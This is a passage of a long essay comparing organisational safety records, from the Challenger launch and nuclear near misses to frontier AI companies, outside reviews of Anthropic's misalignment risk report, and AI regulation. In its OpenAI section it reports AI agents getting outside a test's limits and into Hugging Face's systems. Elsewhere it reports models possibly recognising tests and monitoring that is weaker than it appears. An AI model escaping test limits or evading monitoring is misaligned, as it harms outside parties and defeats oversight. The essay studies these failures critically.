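The military had handled thousands of weapons for decades without an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental war. That record seemed to support high-reliability theory, but it could also have been luck, so Sagan looked for near misses in the archives. If high-reliability theory was right, he should have found few of them, and evidence that commanders had learned from each one. Normal accident theory predicted many strange combinations of small failures, some of them caused by the safety measures themselves.

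He found the second pattern in an incident during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. This triggered alarms at other bases in the region, but at Volk Field in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, ordering fighters armed with nuclear weapons to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they assumed that war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

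In January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near Thule, Greenland. The Air Force had sent it as a backup to watch an American early-warning radar, so that if the radar went silent, commanders would know whether the cause was an attack or a broken line. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the radar, or if one of its bombs had exploded with nuclear force, the crash might have been mistaken for the start of a Soviet attack, the kind of false alarm the flight was meant to prevent.

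La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had never promised perfect safety, or claimed that other organisations could easily copy the unusual ones whose behaviour they described. That is fair, and Sagan's cases have other limits. The bear did not start a war, partly because an officer was there to stop the planes, and a critic could count that as the system working. Sagan also had no dispersed owners of nuclear weapons to compare with the Air Force. His evidence is a good reason to doubt that a clean record means a safe organisation, but it does not support giving the weapons to more people.

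### The Challenger launch

Perrow and Sagan dealt mostly with failures that nobody foresaw. But engineers had predicted the cause of the Challenger disaster the night before the space shuttle broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in sections, and each joint between sections had a pair of rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from leaking out. At ignition, pressure opened the joint slightly and the rubber had to spring out to fill the gap, but cold rubber springs back slowly. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found that gas had got past an O-ring. The rings had been at about 12°C. That July a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that a failure could cost lives.

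For the morning of 28 January, the forecast suggested that the rings would be below freezing. On the evening of the 27th, Thiokol's people in Utah held a conference call with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. This is how the decision changed, according to the presidential commission that investigated the accident:

1. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching unless the rings were at 12°C or warmer. Their vice-president for engineering, Bob Lund, agreed.
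2. NASA managers objected strongly. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Another said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it.
3. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued again for waiting. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, said that management had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.
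4. Four managers, including Lund, voted to launch. Nobody asked the engineers to vote.
5. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.
6. NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a manager in Utah did.
7. The NASA officials with the final say never heard about the argument, because the managers below them did not pass it on.

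This was formally the kind of hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz studied, in which several levels all had to approve, but the upper levels approved the launch without the one fact they needed, so their approval added almost no protection. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe, but that night Boisjoly felt that the engineers had to prove it was unsafe.

The engineers' evidence looked weak because their charts showed only the seven flights with O-ring damage. One of those had launched on a warm day, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The commission later added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights with rings at 17°C or colder, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300. A separate reviewer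 might have found this in an hour, but the call began at 8:45 in the evening, Florida time.

The commission blamed a flawed decision process. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for years and reached a more disturbing conclusion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996): the managers had mostly followed the rules. The trouble began in 1981, when the second shuttle flight came back with a damaged O-ring, which the design did not allow for. Engineers studied the damage, calculated that the joint had a margin of safety, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. They used that decision as a precedent when they saw similar damage again, and widened the limits when it got worse. By 1986 they routinely accepted damage that would have stopped a launch in 1981. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

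Engineers as well as managers took part in it. Thiokol's own staff had approved earlier flights, so Mulloy thought a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch was unreasonable.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reliance on past successful flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little evidence that the next is safe. NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000, while working engineers had told him it was closer to one in 100. The 24 successful flights before the Challenger disaster could not show which estimate was right, because even at a risk of one in 100 there is a 79 per cent chance that 24 flights in a row will succeed. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

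The second was Columbia, in 2003. Pieces of insulating foam had often broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle, and after many safe returns NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem. One piece made a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died. NASA had reformed its safety organisation after Challenger, but it had gone back to accepting a known fault because earlier flights had survived it.

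### Why careful AI development is hard to organise

Many AI companies hope to use weaker AI systems to help make stronger ones safe, and to stop if the next system looks too dangerous. Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, argued in *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* that even if all the technical methods succeed, this plan works only if someone notices when to stop and the company is able to stop.

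Arnold's first worry is that careful work is annoying. Employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules or obey them only on paper, and many engineers have met safety rules that really were pointless. Biology laboratories have stricter rules than AI companies, but a former laboratory worker told Arnold that staff there generally put in as little safety effort as they could get away with. Laboratory heads argued for putting their work in the least restrictive safety category they could justify.

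A pause is also awkward for the managers who order it. Morale falls if they tell staff to stop work, but if they tell staff to find something else to do, some may carry on making the models more capable without supervision. Finding useful work for everyone takes up attention managers need for the dangerous system. Staff who don't know the plan may fear for their jobs and oppose the pause. Arnold, from his own experience as a manager, expected people to put off conversations about a pause even when they knew the right decision. Researchers who disagree can also resign and continue the work elsewhere, which puts pressure on management.

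Arnold found few examples of highly reliable organisations beyond nuclear plants, airports and aircraft carriers. His best example of an organisation becoming much safer was Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa. It reported a large fall in serious safety events after spending eight years changing its management and culture. Arnold did not know exactly what the figure measured and was not sure he believed it. Hospitals also have an easier task, because staff can see when a patient has died and nobody wants it to happen.

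Even so, eight years is a long time in AI. In 2023 Arnold noted that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gave even odds of AGI by 2030. A company that began a Genesis-style change when the post appeared would finish in 2031. Arnold advised new AI companies to stay small until they had a good safety culture and a plan for preserving it as they grew, because a large company has more people who will resist a change. His argument is a reason not to grow quickly, but it gives no reason to think that a lone developer would be careful.

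Companies sometimes hold a product back even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Amodei wrote in 2026 that Anthropic had built its Mythos-class models by February but had not released them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it offered them only to selected partners, for defensive work. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that such choices were expensive but thought other pressures had left Anthropic little choice in several of the cases Amodei listed. The delay applied only to general release, and the company could keep using the models itself. Arnold worried mainly about stopping development, which would have left many of the staff with nothing to do.

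### What reviewers found at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second report on the dangers of its own models, the *Risk Report* (2026). Its section on misalignment argues in steps that the models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from their known faults is low, that a severe unknown fault throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

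The company rated this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also admitted that a gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for misuse, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. In another case, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, AI agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without restrictions or monitoring. Few people would expect an individual developer to publish such a list of mistakes.

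In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) then checked the misalignment argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to cause one, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

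The reason for the rating matters more than the rating. If the models are safe because their abilities are limited, that protection shrinks with each stronger model. Warm weather had protected the shuttle in a similar way during a run of earlier launches.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as fairly lightweight. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

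A second outside review, in November, had better access and went much deeper. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low. However, they were less reassured than the company about its early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

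Outsiders could not check that conclusion properly. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. METR could at least disclose which redactions mattered to its findings. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access. During the project, one co-author received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must withdraw from the review.

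### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had got outside the limits of a test and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR helped investigate and published a detailed report in late August. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was the company's main technical contact with METR.

In early October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak's and Balesni's accounts. Korbak said the company told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He had been warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason,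 according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. In a letter to the company's safety committee, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders said, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They did not say what it was, on the grounds that employment matters are private. They said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They also said they were finalising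 contracts with outside safety assessors.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company that holds dangerous information needs rules about sharing it, and a well-meaning researcher can break them. But because OpenAI kept its evidence private, other employees cannot tell which conduct to avoid, and their safest choice is to say less to outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi expected people to speak less freely whatever had happened. On a carrier, by contrast, the whole crew could see that the seaman who reported his lost tool had earned a commendation.

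How a company treats objectors can depend heavily on outsiders, as it did after the Challenger disaster. McDonald told the presidential commission about the conference call, and Thiokol then moved him to a lesser job. After members of Congress protested, the company put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the same time as the dismissals. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes an essay in which Robinson wrote that AI companies were not nearly careful enough, and that people needed to look past specific rules and new laws to the companies' culture. Thezvi came to think that no law or safety plan would work without a strong safety culture, because people determined to get round rules will manage it. Arnold had reached much the same view in 2023. Thezvi thinks Anthropic's culture is stronger,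 especially among its technical staff, but has met people there who assume that being better run than their rivals will be enough.

### Failures that nobody records

These failures are well documented partly because large organisations leave evidence. Thiokol had memos, charts and a signed recommendation, and the commission could question everyone on the call. States can hide accidents for years, as the Soviet Union did after anthrax leaked from a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979. But many people there still knew that something had gone wrong, whereas when one person works alone, often nobody else knows.

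In 1994 police in Michigan questioned a 17-year-old, David Hahn, because they suspected him of stealing tyres. They found radioactive material in his car. He had been trying to build a small nuclear reactor in his mother's garden shed, and the following year federal workers in protective suits took the shed away. He had no supervisor to refuse permission and no colleague to object, and the authorities learned of the project only by luck. No one can know how many similar projects went undiscovered.

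Comparisons of accident records are distorted when some groups' accidents are more likely to become public than others'. Suppose a group of a hundred large laboratories and a group of a hundred individuals each have ten accidents a year in total, but eight of the laboratories' accidents become public and only one of the individuals' does. The laboratories will appear eight times as dangerous. At those rates, individuals could have four times as many accidents as the laboratories and still appear safer.

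Aviation allows a fairer test, because in the United States the same agency investigates fatal crashes by private pilots and by airlines. Private and other small-scale flying has roughly one fatal accident in every 100,000 hours. American passenger airlines fly about 18 million hours a year, so at that rate they would have about 180 fatal accidents annually. They went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major crash. Better planes, a second pilot and stricter rules explain part of the difference, but much of the rest comes from things that organisations supply, such as checklists, simulators and staff who report near misses.

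Independent developers can get some of this protection by working in public. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a remote computer was taking about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to a back door hidden in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. He could do this because anyone could inspect the software, and he published a warning before the altered version had spread widely. The attacker had spent about two years winning the trust of the program's maintainer, an unpaid volunteer who worked on it largely alone. Nobody had the job of checking the attacker's contributions.

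## Whether governments can supervise a few firms better than many individuals

Governments already pay people to do the kind of checking that nobody did on XZ Utils. Aviation regulators inspect airlines, and medicines regulators inspect drug factories. To do the same for a dangerous technology, a regulator has to find the developers, inspect their work, set suitable rules and punish violations. Each of these tasks gets harder as the number of developers grows.

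### What a regulator has to do

Frontier AI developers are easy to find because they need huge data centres full of specialised chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in their supply chain have only one to three firms worldwide, whereas each item that governments restrict through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A person who alters an open-weight model on a home computer is harder to find because they don't need a large data centre.

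Inspection takes skilled people, who are scarce. The European Union's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR's second review of Anthropic, which dealt with one section of one risk report, took four people 11 weeks, or 44 weeks of work. If each of the 36 officials worked 44 weeks a year and did nothing else, the unit could complete 36 such reviews a year. It could then review each of six companies every two months, or each of a thousand developers about once every 28 years.

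Fines deter less when inspections are rare. Suppose a developer saves $1 million by skipping a safety test. If inspectors are sure to notice, a fine slightly above $1 million removes the financial incentive. If they notice one time in 50, the fine has to exceed $50 million, which few individuals could pay.

Governments can supervise very large groups. The United States has more than 230 million licensed drivers, whom it supervises through driving tests, number plates and police who can watch the roads. But about 40,000 people a year die in American traffic. Society tolerates this because each crash kills few people and officials can learn from past crashes, but the same failure rate would be intolerable among people who engineer viruses.

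Even when there are few developers, officials may not know what those developers are doing. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from the company's blog, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. By the end of the month, it had sent formal questions about safety to some of the leading developers and about copyright to more than 30 other firms, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026).

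National authorities enforce the Act for the far more numerous AI systems that other companies build, and that part is going more slowly. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Having many scattered developers only partly explains the delays, because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late too.

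### Thresholds that pick out the largest developers

A regulator that cannot watch everyone needs a quick way to choose whom to watch. Most frontier AI laws do this by counting the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Belfield explains that they use this measure because a company knows before training how much computing it plans to do, whereas people often learn what a model can do only after training it, when thieves may already have stolen it.

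The EU's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ operations. California's law, SB 53, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. An Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training, performs at most just under 10¹⁵ of the usual 16-bit operations a second. One H100 would take about 3,200 years to reach California's threshold, and 100,000 of them running at full speed would need 12 days, so no developer would cross it by accident.

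California and New York add a revenue test for their strictest duties. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two laws, and Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) describes the EU's powers.

| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Makers of models above 10²⁵ operations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
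| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with yearly revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed and amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will normally allow 72 hours. It will also require large developers to register with the regulator, which will give officials a list of the firms, and to pay towards the regulator's costs.

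These are mostly disclosure laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving officials the power to check their claims. Neither state can simply forbid a release under these laws. The first version of New York's law banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments in March 2026 removed the ban. The EU, by contrast, can restrict a model's access to its market. Illinois has passed a third state law on the same pattern, which requires independent audits from 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

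Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that worry about both the computing and the revenue tests. A harder problem is that the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁴ in four years, which is below even the European threshold. Governments that leave the threshold where it is will miss the weaker developers who acquire that ability, but if they lower it enough to include them, they will soon have hundreds of developers to supervise. Belfield expects thresholds to rise, so that they always apply to a few frontier systems. That keeps the work manageable, but the law then stops covering dangerous abilities once they can be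 built with less computing. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, regardless of the size of any one model. Much of the danger comes from how a company works, such as who can copy the model weights, what its AI agents may do before release, and whether anyone reads the logs. A rule about one model's training can miss these practices.

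A bill before the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, goes some way towards this. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains its tiers. Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish basic information and report incidents. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and a yearly audit. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, about five companies, would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess them continuously. The assessors would examine a company's governance and risk monitoring as well as its models, according to the US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill was still in committee at the last update of LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and it will lapse in January if this Congress doesn't pass it.

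California may go further. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered work on stationing independent verifiers inside frontier companies (Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026)). They would be similar to the resident inspectors the LessWrong commenter proposed in 2023, and the idea is practical only because there are so few sites. But the White House wants Congress to override state AI laws.

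Rules for companies also have gaps. Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything. Such a firm could train a frontier model and still fall below SB 53's revenue threshold. The FRONTIER bill considers spending but also has a revenue requirement. A test based on spending alone would be harder to avoid, although it would never cover hobbyists, and its supporters don't want it to.

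### Licensing the chips

Controlling something that every developer needs lets a government reach developers it has never heard of. The United States does this with advanced AI chips, mainly to hold back China. Until recently, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best American chips but could apparently rent time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of the chips, out of all proportion to the size of their economies.

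The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to end this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips are for a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries, most of them under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip power. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full speed on 16-bit operations, 750 H100s would take five months to reach the EU's training threshold and more than four years to reach California's. The licence requirement therefore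 affects customers much smaller than those the safety laws cover.

BIS adds together the power a customer gets from data centres that share their work, so renting from several linked sites doesn't avoid the limit. Chip sellers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If a foreign data centre can't or won't tell them, BIS will presume the seller knew of a violation, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. In effect, a few sellers have to check many more customers for the government.

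The rule does not depend on whether a developer is careful, and American companies face no such limit at home. Belfield's proposal, by contrast, would let only developers who accept oversight build up large stocks of chips. BIS may also have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and that a bill to give it authority over such rentals has not become law. Chip licences also cannot stop people from using open-weight models they have downloaded, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it and nobody can recall the weights.

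### People who cannot pay for the damage

Regulators have more to do because the prospect of paying for an accident often doesn't make developers careful. The economist Steven Shavell showed why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A court cannot collect more than a person owns, so someone who could cause more harm than their assets would cover has no financial reason to care about the excess.

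Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a precaution that costs $50,000 would remove the risk. The expected harm is $1 million, so the precaution is well worth buying. A company with $10 billion would have to pay for the whole accident, and it buys the precaution. Someone with $100,000 faces at most a thousandth of the cost. Their expected loss is $1,000, and on financial grounds alone they would take the chance. (Prison and conscience still count for something.)

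Compulsory insurance can correct this. An insurer that had to cover the full $100 million would charge about $1 million or insist on the precaution, and either would deter a person with $100,000. But insurance works only if officials know who needs to buy it, so they would still have to find everyone.

Large companies can also limit their liability by handing their riskiest work to small contractors with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that efforts to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about a fifth between 1967 and 1980. If they were right, making big firms liable moved some of the danger to firms that could not pay for the harm they caused.

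Some accidents would ruin even the largest firms. The Tokyo Electric Power Company was one of the largest private electricity companies in the world when its Fukushima nuclear plant melted down in 2011. The Japanese government had to take control of the company the next year, and in 2016 it estimated the total cost of the disaster at 21.5 trillion yen, about $190 billion at the time. Covid-19 cost far more. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that lost output would reach $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024. A company worth $1 trillion that caused a pandemic on that scale could cover about 7 per cent of the loss. That is far more than any individual could pay, but other people would still bear most of the risk.

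American nuclear operators partly solve this by pooling the cost of large accidents. Each buys insurance for its own plant, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. That would have covered less than a tenth of the cost of the Fukushima accident. The scheme depends on a complete list of reactors, of which there are fewer than a hundred, and on owners who can afford to contribute.

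### When companies shape their own rules

Officials who deal with the same five companies every week rely on them for information and may one day want to work for them. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving an industry instead of the public. Capture is easier when there are few firms, for a reason the economist Mancur Olson gave in 1965. If a rule would cost five companies $1 billion each, each will hire lobbyists. A hundred million people who would each gain $50 from the rule have just as much at stake in total, but most of them won't even write a letter.

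Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, sees a conflict of interest in AI safety law. He told Tom's Hardware, for its article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that many of the leading companies' fears are genuine. But the same companies are spending enormous sums while cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese, catch up. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that they were just over four months behind. Restricting those models might reduce misuse and would certainly protect the leading companies' sales. Von Thun fears that governments will let the companies "form a safety cartel", and he would prefer public rules like the EU's.

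So far, the state laws give more evidence of companies loosening rules than of companies using them to shut out rivals. SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions before becoming law, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry. New York's amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties. These laws are also a poor tool for keeping newcomers out, because the revenue test exempts small firms from the costly paperwork.

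The movement of people between government and the companies is harder to avoid. *Trust but Verify*, which advises California on how to apply SB 53, has a co-author who now works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Neither move makes the advice wrong. Regulators need people who understand frontier AI, and the companies want to hire the same people.

Spreading development among many people wouldn't end lobbying, since American farmers and gun owners number in the millions and lobby very effectively. But no single farmer can threaten to withhold the information that officials need to do their jobs.

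### Training that leaves the data centre

Thresholds and chip licences are both based on the assumption that training happens in a few big, visible places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) examined what would happen if it didn't in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. They distinguish between two kinds of training that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a training run over several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms contribute their own machines and no central body is in charge.

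One technical advance helps both large firms and dispersed individuals. Normally, thousands of chips each train a copy of the model on different data and must constantly combine their results over very fast connections. Newer methods let each copy train alone for longer, which can cut communication as much as 500-fold, so that ordinary internet connections are enough. Groups such as Prime Intellect have used these methods to train models with about 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents. The machines that trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 combined their results only once every 38 minutes.

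Distributed training is less of a worry for a regulator because there is still a company to question. Kryś and colleagues see a risk of "compute structuring" in both kinds, where a developer divides a training run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees a job large enough to report. SB 53 would still count the total, so splitting a run would hide the breach without making it legal. The providers could detect the split by sharing records of which machines were exchanging data, but they don't, and a developer could disguise the pattern by combining results less often.

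Decentralised training also threatens governments' ability to shut a system down. At present, even an open-weight model needs specialised chips to run at scale, and most of those chips are in data centres that officials can find. If every machine in a network coordinated directly with the others, officials would have no owner they could order to stop it and no building to close. Nobody had built a fully decentralised network when Kryś and colleagues wrote, though some developers were trying.

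They do not conclude that governments should give up on controlling chips. The new methods spread the computing across different places, but a model still needs just as much of it. The largest companies can adopt every improvement too, so they will probably keep their lead, and export controls will still matter. The models trained over the internet performed worse than others of their size. The start-ups behind them had together raised about $145 million, far less than a single frontier model costs. Decentralised training is therefore less likely to produce the first dangerous system than to reproduce one a few years later, when computing has become cheap.

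### How biologists supervised a scattered field

Recombinant DNA research is the best historical evidence that a government can supervise a scattered field. Hundreds of university laboratories took it up in the 1970s, and some researchers worried about putting genes from a cancer virus into bacteria that live in the human gut.

The 1974 pause began with a letter in which Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses. Researchers complied even though the letter had no legal force. About 140 of them, with some lawyers and journalists, attended the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

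They agreed to match the precautions to the danger. Low-risk work could go ahead on an open bench, while riskier experiments needed sealed laboratories. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. They agreed to defer a few experiments indefinitely.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. These had no legal force either, but a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. The NIH didn't need to inspect every laboratory, because universities set up their own safety committees to protect their funding. Researchers also had to publish to get their next grant, so others could see what they had been doing.

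Two early cases show both the power of this supervision and its limits. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to copy the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach from the journal *Science*, not from an inspector. A few years later Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, gave patients in Italy and Israel an experimental gene treatment after his university had withheld permission. He lost some of his grants, but only after he had treated the patients.

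Private companies were free to ignore the guidelines. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering firm, opened two months before they appeared. Congress considered more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone and passed none. Most companies said they would comply voluntarily, partly to avoid a law, and in 1980 the NIH began reviewing the plans of companies that asked. But a 1977 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, bound every laboratory in the city, however it was funded, and in 1978 Britain made notification compulsory for both public and private laboratories.

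Recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than Berg and his colleagues had feared. It caused no known epidemic, and the NIH relaxed most of the rules within a few years. The system got hundreds of laboratories to largely comply, but it never had to stop anyone who wanted to do harm or did not need a grant.

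## What happens when dangerous capabilities spread to many people

For most of the twentieth century, someone who wanted to start an epidemic had little chance of making a weapon that could kill thousands. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in 2000 that this was about to change.

### Joy's warning and the vulnerable world hypothesis

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, pointed out that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually been large. He expected genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules) to need neither big facilities nor rare materials. "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them," he wrote. Their products might also copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, an engineered organism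 can go on multiplying after its maker releases it.

Joy had a personal reason to worry about individuals. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people with his bombs over 17 years and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought the world was lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

Suppose one adult in a million would release a deadly virus if they could. If 1,000 people have the ability, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1 per cent. For a million people it is 63 per cent, and for ten million it is almost certain. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, unlike the unilateralist's curse, in which a well-meaning person misjudges the situation. Employers can vet the staff of a few laboratories, but nobody can vet ten million strangers.

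In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which also do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at controlling what people do. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today.

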